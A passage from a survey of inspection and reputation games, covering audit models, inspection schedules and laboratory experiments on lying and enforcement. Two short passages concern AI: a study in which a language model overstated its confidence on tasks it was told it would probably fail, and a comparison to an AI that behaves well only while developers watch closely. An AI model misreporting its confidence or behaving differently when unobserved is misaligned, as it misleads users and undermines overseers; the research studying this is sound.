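### Public grants and the first inspection

Ablyatifov and Lukyanov model a grant administrator and an agency that both look ahead and interact repeatedly, with no final period. In each period the administrator can refuse funding, fund the agency without an audit, or fund it under an audit program that inspects projects with a fixed probability. The agency sees this choice before deciding whether to carry out the project or keep the money.

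Suppose a completed project is worth b = 1 to the public, funding costs 0.5, δ = 0.9, and an audit program costs c = 0.10 and inspects half of the projects. Without audits, a strategic agency would always keep the money, so funding would be worthwhile only for agencies with a reputation above 0.5. With them, the equilibrium has these regions:

| Reputation (λ) | Administrator | Strategic agency |
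| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.19 | Refuses funding | Receives nothing |
| 0.19 to 0.90 | Funds every project under the audit program | Completes some projects and keeps the money from the rest |
| Exactly 0.90 | Audits 78% of the time and funds without audits otherwise | Completes a project only if the audit program covers it |
| Above 0.90 | Funds without audits | Keeps every grant |

The upper boundary is the trust threshold, 1 − c/b. At that reputation, using the audit program makes a strategic agency complete the project, which is worth b(1 − λ) on average. Above the threshold, that average value is less than c.

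The lower boundary is the trust threshold multiplied by (F + c)/(b + δqv). Here F is the cost of funding, q is the chance of an inspection, and v = (b − F − c)/(1 − δ) is what an agency at the trust threshold is worth to the administrator. In the example this gives 0.9 × 0.6/2.8, or about 0.19. A committed honest agency that starts below the boundary never receives a grant, so it can never show that it is honest.

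If an agency's reputation is between the boundaries, the first inspection determines whether it keeps its funding. Consider 100 agencies with a reputation of 0.5, 50 of them honest and 50 strategic. The first inspection comes after two periods on average, and reputation doesn't change before then. A strategic agency completes its project one time in nine, so the inspection clears the 50 honest agencies and about 5.6 strategic ones. The other 44.4 lose their funding permanently. Of the cleared agencies, 90 percent are honest, so their reputation rises to exactly the trust threshold of 0.9 and stays there.

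A strategic agency completes a project to gain the chance of later grants that arrive without an audit, so audits work only if the administrator leaves some grants unaudited. At the threshold, 22 percent of grants are unaudited and the agency can keep them, so w in the repeated-dealing condition is 0.22g. The condition then requires an inspection rate of 0.1/(0.9 × 0.22), or about one half, which is the rate the program provides.

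Audits after the first clean result no longer show who is honest, but without them a strategic agency would keep all its grants.

### Cheaper audits compared with better ones

The next table shows the same 100 agencies under two improvements to the audit program. The first halves its cost. The second keeps the cost at 0.10 but inspects three quarters of projects instead of half.

| | Original program | Cheaper (c = 0.05) | Better detection |
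| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust threshold | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Lowest reputation that gets funding | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Agencies that keep their funding, out of 100 | 55.6 | 52.6 | 55.6 |
| Unaudited share of grants after a clean inspection | 22% | 22% | 15% |
| Projects completed in the long run, per 100 original agencies | 54.3 | 52.0 | 54.7 |
| Administrator's value per agency | 1.74 | 1.89 | 1.88 |

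Cheaper audits make the administrator better off but reduce the number of projects that agencies complete. Because the trust threshold is higher, a clean inspection must now be stronger evidence of honesty, which requires that fewer strategic agencies pass. Each strategic agency now completes its project one time in 19 while it waits for the first inspection, instead of one in nine. More of them therefore lose their funding and never complete the projects they would have completed under later audits.

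In each later period, for every 100 original agencies, the public loses benefits worth 2.3, while the administrator saves 2.3 on audits and 1.5 on grants. A ministry would call the reform a failure if it counted completed projects, but a success if it looked only at agencies still receiving money, because those agencies now complete 98.9 percent of their projects instead of 97.8 percent.

Better detection doesn't change the threshold, so the same number of agencies keep their funding. The first inspection comes sooner, and because later audits are more likely to catch an agency, the administrator needs to offer fewer unaudited grants as a reward. Strategic agencies that survive therefore complete more projects.

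That comparison leaves out the cost of the extra inspections. If each inspection costs 0.20, inspecting three quarters of projects raises the cost of the program from 0.10 to 0.15. Completed projects rise to 57.5, but the administrator's value falls slightly, to 1.71. The higher cost lowers the trust threshold to 0.85, so more strategic agencies keep their funding.

The drop in completed projects applies only to agencies that would face audits at either cost. An agency with a reputation of 0.18 gets no funding under the original program but does under the cheaper one, so lower costs lead to more projects from such agencies. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov also show that the equilibrium no longer holds if the administrator can choose a somewhat lighter audit program or hide its choice until the agency has acted.

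### Failures that might be honest mistakes

Inspections in this model never produce a bad report on an honest agency. Suppose they sometimes did, and that honest and strategic agencies both completed every audited project. The administrator would then have to treat any bad report as an error and leave the agency's reputation unchanged. A strategic agency could keep the money without hurting its reputation, so it would no longer complete every project.

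Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, found the same difficulty in a two-period model of an AI system that reports how confident it is about a task. A user reads the report and decides whether to hand over the task or do it herself. The system earns a fee for every task it receives. Some systems always report honestly. The user learns about the system only if she hands over the task, and even then she sees only whether the task succeeded.

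Complete honesty is not an equilibrium in either period. If the user expected complete honesty, she would attribute every failure to bad luck, and an overconfident report would not hurt the system's reputation. In the final period, if the user hands over a task only when the system reports high confidence, every strategic system reports high confidence. In the earlier period, a system that expects to fail may also understate its confidence, because the user then does the task herself and never sees the system fail.

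Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the system's place and told the model its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

### Records that leave out undetected lies

A receiver often knows only a sender's public score, and some lies never affect it. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model a seller of refurbished phones on an online marketplace. Admitting that a phone is in poor condition always counts in the seller's favor, but lying about it counts against the seller only if someone detects and records the lie. Good phones don't affect the score because they give the seller no opportunity to lie.

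Suppose the seller lies about 30 percent of its bad phones and a fifth of those lies reach the record. Out of 100 bad phones, the record then contains 70 honest descriptions and 6 lies. The seller's score settles at 70/76, or 92 percent, although its true rate of honesty is 70 percent. In general, if u is the share of bad phones it lies about and γ is the share of lies recorded, the score settles at

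(1 − u)/(1 − u + γu).

The gap between the score and the truth is widest for sellers who lie fairly often. With γ = 0.2, a seller that is honest about only 31 percent of its bad phones has a score of 69 percent.

A seller can exploit this gap. In one of Arcaklioglu and Eksin's examples, 30 percent of phones are good, 30 percent of lies reach the record, and a customer loses as much on a bad phone as they gain on a good one. The seller does best by lying about half of its bad phones. Its score is then 77 percent, so customers think it lies about only 23 percent of its bad phones, and it sells 42 percent of all its phones. If customers knew the detection rate and corrected for it, the seller would sell 30 percent. In this model, the whole gain from managing a score comes from the lies that don't reach the record. The result depends on customers taking scores at face value, and Arcaklioglu and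 Eksin assume this without explaining how customers came to do so.

Unlike Sobel's sender, this seller has little reason to build up its reputation and then exploit it. When the score moves slowly, no such cycle earns more than holding the score at the best steady level. Cycles become profitable if demand is seasonal, since the seller can save its lies for the busy months.

Correcting a score requires knowing what share of lies go unrecorded. A seller with a score of 92 percent lies about 8 percent of its bad phones if every lie is recorded, 15 percent if half are, and 30 percent if a fifth are.

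## Long relationships and the inspector's own reputation

In the grant model, an agency makes a new decision each period about whether to keep the money. But the receiver often wants to know about something that lasts, such as whether a supplier's factory is safe. Achim and Knoepfle call this quality. It is either good or bad, and it can change only when an unpredictable shock arrives. The more effort the sender is making then, the more likely quality is to be good afterwards.

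The receiver sees neither quality nor effort. At every moment it decides whether to approve the sender, for example by paying out aid, and whether to pay c for an inspection that reveals current quality. It can't commit to either decision, and it can't impose fines. The sender's reputation is now the probability that quality is good, not the probability that the sender is committed to honesty.

For example, suppose a shock comes once every ten years on average and both sides discount the future at 20 percent a year. The receiver gains 1 a year by approving a good-quality sender and loses 1 a year by approving a bad-quality one, so it approves whenever the sender's reputation is above 0.5. Approval is worth 2.8 a year to the sender, full effort costs the sender 1 a year, and an inspection costs the receiver c = 1.

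An inspection that finds good quality raises reputation to 1, and the receiver has no reason to pay for another one soon. During this period of blind trust, the sender makes no effort. Effort would benefit the sender only at the next inspection, which is years away, and another shock might undo it first. Reputation therefore declines, to 0.90 after one year and 0.61 after five. After 5.3 years it reaches 0.59, where the oversight region begins and the receiver is unsure enough to consider an inspection.

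Achim and Knoepfle see a similar break at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which leaves at least two years between inspections.

### Random checks when trust is falling, scheduled checks when it is recovering

If the receiver always inspected after exactly 5.3 years, the sender in this example would work hard just before the visit. Reputation would then stop falling, and the receiver would prefer to delay the inspection. As in the one-shot game, both sides therefore have to randomize or compromise. Once the break ends, the receiver inspects at random at a constant rate, with an average wait of about seven months in the example. The sender makes some effort and gradually increases it until the inspection arrives, which keeps the receiver indifferent between inspecting and waiting.

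After a failed inspection, the sender's reputation is zero and the receiver withdraws approval. Both sides then want another inspection, the sender once quality has improved, because passing restores approval, and the receiver once the sender has worked long enough to make an improvement likely. The sender can therefore work at full effort through a period of blind distrust, and the receiver can inspect on a date that both foresee. The sender's reputation is still too low for approval on that date, so the receiver never resumes approval without a successful inspection.

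The difference lies in how past effort affects the value of a check. More past effort makes good quality more likely. This makes a check less valuable when the receiver is approving, because it is less likely to find bad quality, and more valuable when the receiver is not approving, because it is more likely to find good quality.

Recovery after a failed inspection depends on both sides expecting it. If the receiver expects no effort from the sender, it never inspects again, and the sender, expecting no inspection, never works. The relationship can therefore end at the first failed inspection even where recovery was possible. Achim and Knoepfle cite Pakistan and Kenya as cases of recovery, where donors froze aid because of rising corruption and resumed it after the freeze led to reforms.

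Letting the sender report an improvement can help the receiver. In one equilibrium, the receiver inspects as soon as it hears a report, and some reports are false. If all reports were true, the receiver would skip the inspection, and then every sender would report an improvement. A false report doesn't hurt the sender, because the inspection only confirms what the receiver already believed. Where this equilibrium exists, the receiver does at least as well as it would with recovery but no reports. Reports are useless while the receiver is approving, since the sender would say whatever kept inspectors away.

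### How cheaper checks can end all effort

In the example, effort costs the sender 1 a year and a shock comes once in ten years, so protecting quality against one shock costs 10 on average. The sender therefore gains from effort only if passing an inspection is worth more than 10. The next table shows what happens as inspections become cheaper, assuming that the first failed inspection ends the relationship.

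| Inspection cost (c) | Break after a clean inspection | Average further wait | Value of passing, to the sender | Does the sender ever work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.3 years | 7 months | 11.7 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 3.5 years | 4 months | 11.0 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 2.1 years | 6 weeks | 10.3 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 1.0 year | None | 9.8 | No |

When a check costs less, the receiver is willing to check at a higher reputation, so the break is shorter. The break is the part of the reward that the sender keeps whatever happens to quality, so shortening it makes passing worth less. To keep the sender working for this smaller reward, inspection has to come sooner after the break ends, which reduces the reward again. When c falls below about 0.10, even an immediate inspection can't make effort worthwhile, so the receiver inspects on a fixed schedule and the sender never works. An equilibrium with recovery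 can't exist either, because the sender would need an even larger reward to work for years without approval before the inspection that restores it.

The receiver still gains from the change. When c falls from 1 to 0.05, the relationship's value just after a clean inspection rises from 2.1 to 3.0 for the receiver and falls from 11.7 to 9.8 for the sender. In the equilibrium with effort, the receiver was indifferent between checking and waiting, so the sender's effort had brought the receiver no net benefit. The party that pays for the checks is better off and the party being checked behaves worse, as with the grant administrator whose cheaper audits led to fewer completed projects.

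By Achim and Knoepfle's formulas, the result holds only for some senders who wouldn't work even under constant observation. They mean to exclude all such senders, but the condition they state lets some in, including the one in the example. If checks were free and continuous, approval would last exactly as long as good quality did, which would be worth 2.8/0.3, or about 9.3, to this sender. That is less than 10, so the sender still wouldn't work. If approval were worth more than 3 a year, an equilibrium with effort would survive however cheap checks became.

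### Inspection schedules with commitment

A receiver who could commit would do better. In Achim and Knoepfle's model, if the relationship is worth having, such a receiver would eventually inspect at a fixed rate and always approve, and the sender would always work.

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, work out the best inspection schedule for a regulator who wants full effort from a firm that values its reputation for quality. Inspections motivate the firm and give the regulator information, which the regulator values for its own sake. The regulator should inspect at regular intervals if information is the main concern, or at random, with the same chance at every moment, if the main concern is motivation.

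Inspecting at random, with a constant chance of a visit at any time, requires fewer inspections than a fixed schedule because a schedule motivates the firm unevenly. Suppose the motivating effect of an inspection falls at a rate of 30 percent a year the further away it is, and the firm works only if at least half of that effect remains. Scheduled inspections then have to be no more than 2.3 years apart, or the firm would stop working just after each one. Random inspections can be 3.3 years apart on average, because the firm never knows that the next one is far off.

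The best policy can also combine the two. In their 2018 version, Varas and colleagues describe a regulator who keeps one list of recently inspected firms and another of the rest, and inspects firms at random from the second list. Each firm gets a break after an inspection, as in the model without commitment, but here it keeps working during the break.

The best timing of inspections also depends on what the worker's effort achieves. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (2023) models a long project that ends in a breakthrough or a breakdown, where the employer fires the worker if an inspection finds them shirking. The employer should inspect at regular intervals if effort mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and at random times if it mainly delays breakdowns.

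### Receivers who look at only part of the record

Many receivers deal with a sender once and can learn about it only from its past dealings with others. Liu (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics*, studies customers who arrive one after another and must pay to see what a firm did before. Only the firm knows whether it is good or opportunistic.

When customers must pay for records of a firm's past dealings, an opportunistic firm can restore its reputation repeatedly. It behaves well until its last dishonest dealing is older than any record a customer will buy, then exploits the customers who trust it most, and starts again. If nobody buys more than the last five records, for instance, five honest dealings are enough to hide a dishonest one.

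In Liu's model, all customers face the same decision, so their checking follows no pattern over time. Perret and colleagues, who define trust as reduced monitoring, study players who deal with the same partner repeatedly and change how closely they monitor that partner. They examine which strategies spread when players copy those that earn more instead of calculating an equilibrium.

Tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move, so it has to check every round. A trusting strategy does the same until the partner has cooperated three more times than it has not, and then checks only one round in four. If mutual cooperation earns each player 1 a round and a check costs 0.25, two tit-for-tat players each spend 0.25 a round on checking. Two trusting players each spend an average of about 0.07 a round over 50 rounds.

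In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, higher monitoring costs make tit-for-tat rarer. Of the five strategies that Perret and colleagues allow, the trusting one is the most common at intermediate costs, and always defecting is the most common at high costs. Making trusting strategies available raises cooperation at every cost they examine, even though one of the added strategies exploits trust by cooperating until the partner relaxes and then defecting. This defection goes undetected for about four rounds on average. Perret and colleagues liken this strategy to an AI system that behaves well only while its developers watch closely.

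Reduced monitoring matters less in games where cooperating is already the best reply to a cooperative partner, and it hardly affects cooperation there unless players sometimes defect by mistake. A trusting player often misses the mistake and keeps cooperating, while a tit-for-tat player always sees it and retaliates. The model can't show whether people would check more or less as costs changed, because it fixes how often trusting players check and assumes that a player who catches a defection never trusts that partner again.

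### What a conviction tells other offenders

So far only the sender has had a reputation. Senders also form beliefs about the inspector, and those beliefs can determine whether they lie. For example, offending tends to fall for a while after law enforcers publicize a success. Dilmé and Garrett (2019), in *Residual Deterrence*, explain this by the inspector's costs of starting enforcement, such as hiring specialized staff, doing research and coordinating personnel.

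When inspection has start-up costs, a recent conviction is good evidence that someone is still inspecting, because the office has evidently paid those costs and can continue cheaply. It would be weak evidence if each inspection were a separate decision with a separate cost. After a conviction, potential offenders hold back until they think enforcement may have lapsed. Achim and Knoepfle point out that an inspector in this model can show vigilance only by catching somebody, so it has most reason to inspect when it expects people to misbehave.

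### When a missed audit looks like weakness

The opposite signal is an audit that doesn't happen. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, whose final period supplied the formulas for the one-shot game, Lukyanov separates an inspector's willingness to audit from its ability. A constrained inspector rarely manages an audit whatever it does. A functioning one chooses between low and high effort, and even with low effort it audits more often than a constrained one. The firm doesn't know which kind of inspector it faces, and the inspector doesn't know whether the firm is committed or strategic. The relationship ends if an audit exposes a violation.

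Constrained inspectors miss more audits, so a missed audit is evidence that the inspector is constrained. It gives no evidence about the firm, because nobody checked it. Suppose a constrained inspector audits 2 percent of the time and a functioning one at least 20 percent. Each missed audit then multiplies the odds that the inspector is constrained by at least 0.98/0.80, or 1.225. Ten missed audits in a row raise that probability from 50 percent to at least 88 percent.

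Lukyanov works out a two-period example. It uses the payoffs of the one-shot game (g = 1, f = 4, r = ℓ = 1 and c = 0.3) and a discount factor of 0.9. Checks expose 98 percent of violations, and 5 percent of firms are committed to complying. Constrained inspectors audit 2 percent of the time, and functioning ones audit anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the time.

| | First period | Second period, after a clean audit | Second period, after no audit |
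| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the inspector is constrained | 72% | 7% | 89% |
| Audit rate of a functioning inspector | 68% | 22% | 98% |
| Audit rate the firm expects | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| Violation rate | 46% | 15% | 95% |
| Probability of an undetected violation | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.83 |

A firm is deterred from violating only if it expects an audit rate of about 20 percent. After a missed audit, it thinks the inspector is so likely to be constrained that it would expect a rate of only 13 percent even if a functioning inspector tried as hard as it could. Every strategic firm therefore violates. A functioning inspector knows that 95 percent of firms are violating, so it finds audits well worth their cost and tries as hard as it can. It can't convince the firm of this in advance, because only an audit can prove its capacity.

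Cheaper inspections would not reduce violations at this point, since a functioning inspector is already making its maximum effort and a constrained one can't do more. The inspector may not want to avoid the trap, because it gains from exposing violations. A functioning inspector expects to earn about 0.58 in the second period after a missed audit and to lose 0.15 after a clean one, which makes it less willing to audit in the first period. In the one-shot game it would audit once 15 percent of firms were violating, but here the rate has to reach 46 percent.

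### How far the capacity trap extends

The two-period example describes one equilibrium that Lukyanov constructed. For relationships with no final date, he proves that a long enough run of missed audits leads to the same behavior in every equilibrium, provided that the firm's reputation starts low enough. With one set of values and a discount factor of 0.9, the proof requires 575 missed audits in a row, and it guarantees only that such a run has a probability of at least about one in 220,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, it requires 9,892. These numbers don't show how likely the trap is, because a much shorter run may be enough to cause it and the probability is only a lower bound.

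The argument also requires a functioning inspector to audit clearly more often than a constrained one, even when making little effort. Otherwise, a missed audit might be a sign of laziness rather than weakness. The trap isn't permanent. Each clean audit makes the firm look more honest and the inspector more capable, and enough of them in a row take the relationship out of the range where the proof applies. The proof doesn't establish what the two sides do after that.

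The paper's 2025 version, *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, used a different model, in which inspections were public and both the sender and the receiver followed cutoff rules. Its text is inconsistent with its formula on whether a higher inspection cost raises or lowers the reputation at which the receiver stops checking, so this version can't settle that question.

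If a missed audit does harm by suggesting that the inspector is weak, an enforcement system might do better by raising its minimum capacity, even if its best inspectors can then audit less often. Lukyanov compares two systems that audit 11.2 percent of the time on average when functioning inspectors make full effort. Constrained inspectors audit 10 percent of the time and functioning ones 70 percent in the first system, compared with 10.6 and 40 percent in the second. A missed audit is weaker evidence of a constrained inspector in the second system, and the expected social loss over two periods is slightly lower, at 12.94 compared with 12.96. The comparison leaves out the cost of building either system, and it holds only if the harm an audit is expected to prevent exceeds the audit's cost.

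A researcher who sees only that a firm has gone years without a recorded violation cannot tell whether the firm is honest or its inspector is weak. In one of Lukyanov's examples, 20 percent of firms are committed to complying and 98 percent of inspectors are constrained. After one period, constrained inspectors oversee 99.2 percent of the remaining violating firms, because functioning inspectors have caught most of theirs. But the share of all surviving relationships that pair a violating firm with a constrained inspector falls from 78.4 to 77.6 percent, because every honest firm survives. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher needs a record of the audits that found nothing, but administrative data may list only violations and closures.

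## Tests in the laboratory and in the field

In a laboratory, researchers can set the cost of a check and record every lie, including those nobody catches, but their subjects are mostly students playing for small sums. Field studies involve people with more at stake, though researchers usually have to estimate how many lies went undetected.

### Whether a higher penalty reduces lying

The one-shot game predicts that a higher penalty leads to fewer inspections and leaves lying unchanged. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect", meaning that each side's incentives change only the other side's behavior. Some field studies find that harsher penalties reduce crime, and others don't. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, introduced a laboratory experiment to test the prediction.

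For *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Heiko Rauhut and Marcel Junker ran experiments with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, and each of the others could inspect one potential thief. A thief gained 5 points and kept them even if caught, while the victim lost 10. Inspectors paid 5 points to inspect and received 10 if they exposed a theft. The penalty for being caught was 6 points in 15 rounds and 25 points in another 15. Partners changed every round.

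An inspector breaks even when half of the potential thieves steal, whatever the penalty, so theft should stay at 50 percent. A thief breaks even when inspectors check about 83 percent of the time at the lower penalty and 20 percent of the time at the higher one. The table compares these predictions with what people did. Each observed range covers the middle half of the 15 rounds.

| | Theft, penalty 6 | Theft, penalty 25 | Inspection, penalty 6 | Inspection, penalty 25 |
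| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 83% | 20% |
| Quantal response | 55% | 34% | 51% | 46% |
| Impulse balance | 69% | 33% | 53% | 20% |
| Observed, penalty raised midway | 54–66% | 33–46% | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| Observed, penalty lowered midway | 64–72% | 44–52% | 54–64% | 42–56% |

Theft was about 20 percentage points lower under the higher penalty, whichever penalty came first. Inspectors looked less often when the penalty was high, as predicted, but the drop was much too small to cancel the penalty's effect on thieves.

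Both sides took their own payoffs into account to some extent. At the higher penalty, with an inspection rate of 40 percent, a theft changed the thief's score by an average of 5 − 0.4 × 25 = −5 points. Most people didn't steal, but a large minority did.

Quantal response equilibrium, a theory that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, assumes this kind of behavior. People don't always choose the better option, but they choose it more often when its advantage is larger, and each side responds to the other's imperfect choices. The figures in the table assume that when one option is worth x points more than the other, people choose it e^(0.1x) times as often. Under these assumptions, a higher penalty reduces theft directly, and inspectors only partly offset the reduction by inspecting less.

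Impulse balance, a theory developed by Reinhard Selten and colleagues, assumes that people look back after each round and feel pulled towards whichever choice would have paid more. Losses count twice as much as missed gains. A caught thief is only 1 point worse off than an honest person at the lower penalty but 20 points worse off at the higher one, so getting caught then pulls much harder towards honesty. The theory predicts that behavior settles where the pulls in each direction are equal.

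If each thief and inspector are modelled as playing a separate two-person game, impulse balance fits the results well at the lower penalty but predicts too few inspections at the higher one. Quantal response predicts the size of the fall in theft about right but tends to underestimate the level of theft. Researchers can also adjust a number in it to fit the data (0.1 here), so a good fit is less impressive.

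Rauhut and Junker offer a similar explanation based on computer simulations. In one version, simulated people misjudge how often others steal or inspect, and no amount of this error reproduces the results. Another version matches the results well when people correctly remember everything they have seen but their decisions are about half random. Without any randomness, theft and inspection swing up and down around the mixed equilibrium.

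They conclude that punishment works because people are only partly rational. The experiment is good evidence against the simple mixed equilibrium, but it doesn't show that the equilibrium fails because people are irrational. Some participants may dislike stealing, and some inspectors may enjoy catching thieves. The mathematics of quantal response is the same whether the randomness comes from mistakes or from private tastes like these. As the example with varying inspection costs showed, differences among inspectors can make a penalty effective even when nobody makes a mistake. Fifteen rounds may also be too few for people to reach an equilibrium.

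### What offenders infer from a penalty

Penalties may deter people who don't foresee that inspectors will relax. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, looked for this mistake in people's beliefs with an online experiment. The 675 participants played once, in groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. Another paid to set the chance of detection between 25 and 85 percent. The potential offender saw the penalty but not the chance of detection, and could earn money by correctly guessing that chance for each possible penalty.

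On average, offenders expected the same chance of detection at every penalty, but 34 percent expected detection to rise with the penalty and 33 percent expected it to fall, while the rest expected no change or showed no clear pattern. Most offenders therefore did not reason like Tsebelis's, who expect a harsher penalty to come with less enforcement. People took the money less often when the penalty was above its lowest level.

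They would have been wrong to expect it here. When a computer picked the penalty, enforcers chose about the same chance of detection regardless of its size, but when a participant picked it, higher penalties went with a higher chance of detection. Only 4 of these 151 participant-chosen groups used the highest penalty, so there is little evidence at that level. In some groups, the same person set both the penalty and the chance of detection, and a strict person may simply prefer more of both.

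Enforcers in this experiment earned nothing for catching an offender. They paid for detection because they cared about the charity or wanted to punish offenders, so they had no break-even point like the one that makes Tsebelis's inspectors cut back. The result is therefore stronger evidence about what offenders believe than about how a tax office or police force would respond to higher penalties.

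### Employers and employees who keep meeting

Many inspectors deal with the same people repeatedly, whereas changing partners every round keeps each encounter close to a one-shot game. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015) had 178 people at the University of Nottingham play in fixed pairs for at least 70 rounds. In each round, the employee chose whether to work and the employer chose whether to inspect. Work cost the employee 15 points and earned the employer 40. The employee received a wage of 20 unless an inspection found them shirking. An inspection cost the employer 15.

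In the one-shot equilibrium, employers inspect 75 percent of the time and employees shirk just as often. In the 17 pairs that played this basic game, employers inspected 70 percent of the time, but employees shirked only 46 percent.

With so little shirking, inspections weren't worth their immediate cost. Inspecting a shirker saved the employer 20 − 15 = 5 points, while inspecting a worker lost 15. Employees shirked 46 percent of the time, so an inspection lost 0.54 × 15 − 0.46 × 5 = 5.8 points on average. Quantal response can't explain the inspection rate, because it predicts that employers who lose by inspecting will inspect less than half the time. Impulse balance predicts that employers will inspect half the time and employees will shirk 60 percent of the time.

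Repetition is a more likely explanation. As in Andreozzi's model of an inspector who plans ahead, an employer may inspect now to discourage later shirking. Nosenzo and colleagues show that fixed pairs could in theory do much better if the employer never inspected and the employee shirked only once every several rounds, but the pairs didn't achieve this.

Other pairs played the same game, but after each round the employer could spend up to 5 points to punish or reward the employee, who lost or gained three times that amount. In some of these pairs, the employer could do this only after an inspection.

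| What the employer could add | Inspections | Shirking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 70% | 46% |
| Punishment, only after an inspection | 56% | 29% |
| Punishment at any time | 55% | 29% |
| Reward, only after an inspection | 76% | 29% |
| Reward at any time | 32% | 15% |

These options to punish or reward clearly mattered in fixed pairs, although they should not matter in a single encounter, where a selfish employer would never pay to use them. This supports the repeated models' general claim that future dealings can discourage dishonesty.

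Rewards worked best when employers could give them without inspecting. Employers who didn't inspect rewarded 95 percent of the employees who had worked, usually with the maximum amount. Employees who received that amount shirked in 2 percent of the following rounds. Punishment had less visible effect afterwards. Employees who received the maximum punishment shirked again 29 to 52 percent of the time, compared with 38 to 50 percent for those who went unpunished. Employers chose whom to punish, though, and may have picked the employees most likely to shirk again. The threat of punishment may also have deterred people who never needed punishing.

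Unlike punishment, rewards let the two sides share the benefits of less shirking. With punishment, nearly all the gain went to the employer.

These results don't contradict the prediction that bonuses can increase lying. That prediction is about bonuses paid automatically to honest people when the receiver checks them. Here the employer decided whether to pay, and could withdraw the reward from an employee who shirked.

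The experiment is also less informative about the value of finding out the truth, because an employer could tell from the payoffs whether an employee had worked, even without an inspection. An inspection provided the formal evidence needed to withhold the wage, just as a dismissal might require documents proving conduct that everyone already knew about.

### Making liars pay for the inspection

A receiver who finds inspections too expensive might charge the cost to the people caught lying. Higashida (2019), in *Burden of Inspection Costs and Effectiveness of Environmental Regulations*, tested this rule with 80 students at Kwansei Gakuin University in Japan. A producer chose between a clean method, which cost 15 or 30 points, and a dirty one, which was free but did 40 points of damage. The producer then reported a method to an inspector, who could pay 30 or 60 points to find out which one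 was used. A producer caught falsely reporting the clean method paid 40 points in compensation and a fine of 10.

The inspector paid for every inspection in the first 20 rounds. In the next 25, with new partners, a producer caught lying paid instead. Exposing a liar was worth only 50 to the inspector, so when an inspection cost 60, in theory nobody would inspect under the first rule and every producer would pollute and lie. Under the second rule, at the same inspection cost, 45 percent of producers would use the clean method. Inspectors would check 14 percent of the time if the clean method cost 15 and 27 percent if it cost 30.

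When an inspection cost 60, producers used the clean method significantly more often after the change. But they had already used it in the earlier rounds, when in theory nobody should have, and inspectors checked about as often under both rules. When an inspection cost 30, the change had no clear effect on producers or inspectors.

All the pairs played under the two rules in the same order, so experience may explain some of the increase in clean production. Clean production did not increase at the lower inspection cost, which is some evidence against this, but only 10 pairs played at that cost. Producers also used the clean method more often if their partner had inspected frequently in the previous four rounds. They were learning from their partner's inspections, and the one-shot prediction does not account for such learning.

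Inspectors checked less often when inspections cost more. The theory predicts this for this game, although in the one-shot result the inspection cost doesn't affect the inspection rate. Under the original rule, a cost of 60 makes every inspection a loss. Under the new rule, the liar's penalty includes the inspection cost, so fewer inspections are enough to deter lying when the cost is higher. If the clean method costs 15, the predicted inspection rate falls from 19 to 14 percent when the inspection cost rises from 30 to 60.

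The new rule mostly moved money from producers to inspectors and changed the total payoff little. In a further test with 26 students, even the clean method caused damage one time in five, compared with four times in five for the dirty method. In this test, the new rule increased both clean production and inspections, and the extra costs reduced the total payoff.

### Paying to learn whether one was deceived

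Inspections in these games can lead to a fine or a lost wage. People may also want to know whether someone lied to them even when the answer can't change anything. Poulsen and Zevallos-Porles (2019), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Endogenous Ex-Post Information Acquisition*, studied this with 324 students at the University of East Anglia. The sender knew that one option paid both players £10 and that the other paid the sender £14 and the receiver £6. The receiver didn't know these amounts. The sender said which option was better for the receiver, and the receiver then chose one.

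| What the receiver could learn after choosing | Senders who lied | Receivers who found out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only their own payment | 26% | None |
| The truth, automatically | 23% | All |
| The truth, free on request | 24% | 93% |
| The truth, for £1 | 33% | 23% |

Nearly a quarter of receivers paid the £1, although the game was already over and a receiver interested only in money would never have paid. Receivers who could learn the truth could also write the sender a message, and those who discovered a lie often wrote angry ones. They may have paid to be able to scold or thank the sender, or just out of curiosity, but the experiment can't separate these motives.

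Senders lied about as often in all four versions. This suggests that exposure does little to deter lying unless the liar also loses something, which is why most of the models include a fine or a loss of future business. Receivers expected exposure to deter lying more than it did. Only 10 percent thought the sender had lied when the truth would come out automatically, compared with 28 percent when it would stay hidden.

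Each version had only about 40 pairs, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Poulsen and Zevallos-Porles also cite a 2015 experiment by Greenberg and colleagues in which people lied less when the receiver was certain to learn the truth.

The results support the assumption that some senders are honest even when lying pays. More than 80 percent of receivers followed the advice they got, so a lie would usually have earned the sender an extra £4. About three quarters of senders still told the truth. Some of them may have expected the receiver to do the opposite of what they said, but most senders thought the receiver would follow their advice.

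In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) studied checks that come before the receiver's decision but reveal only part of the truth. The sender saw two numbers from 1 to 9 and made a claim about both. The receiver wanted to accept only if the sum was high enough, while the sender always wanted the receiver to accept. Receivers earned significantly more when they could see one of the numbers than when they had only the sender's claim.

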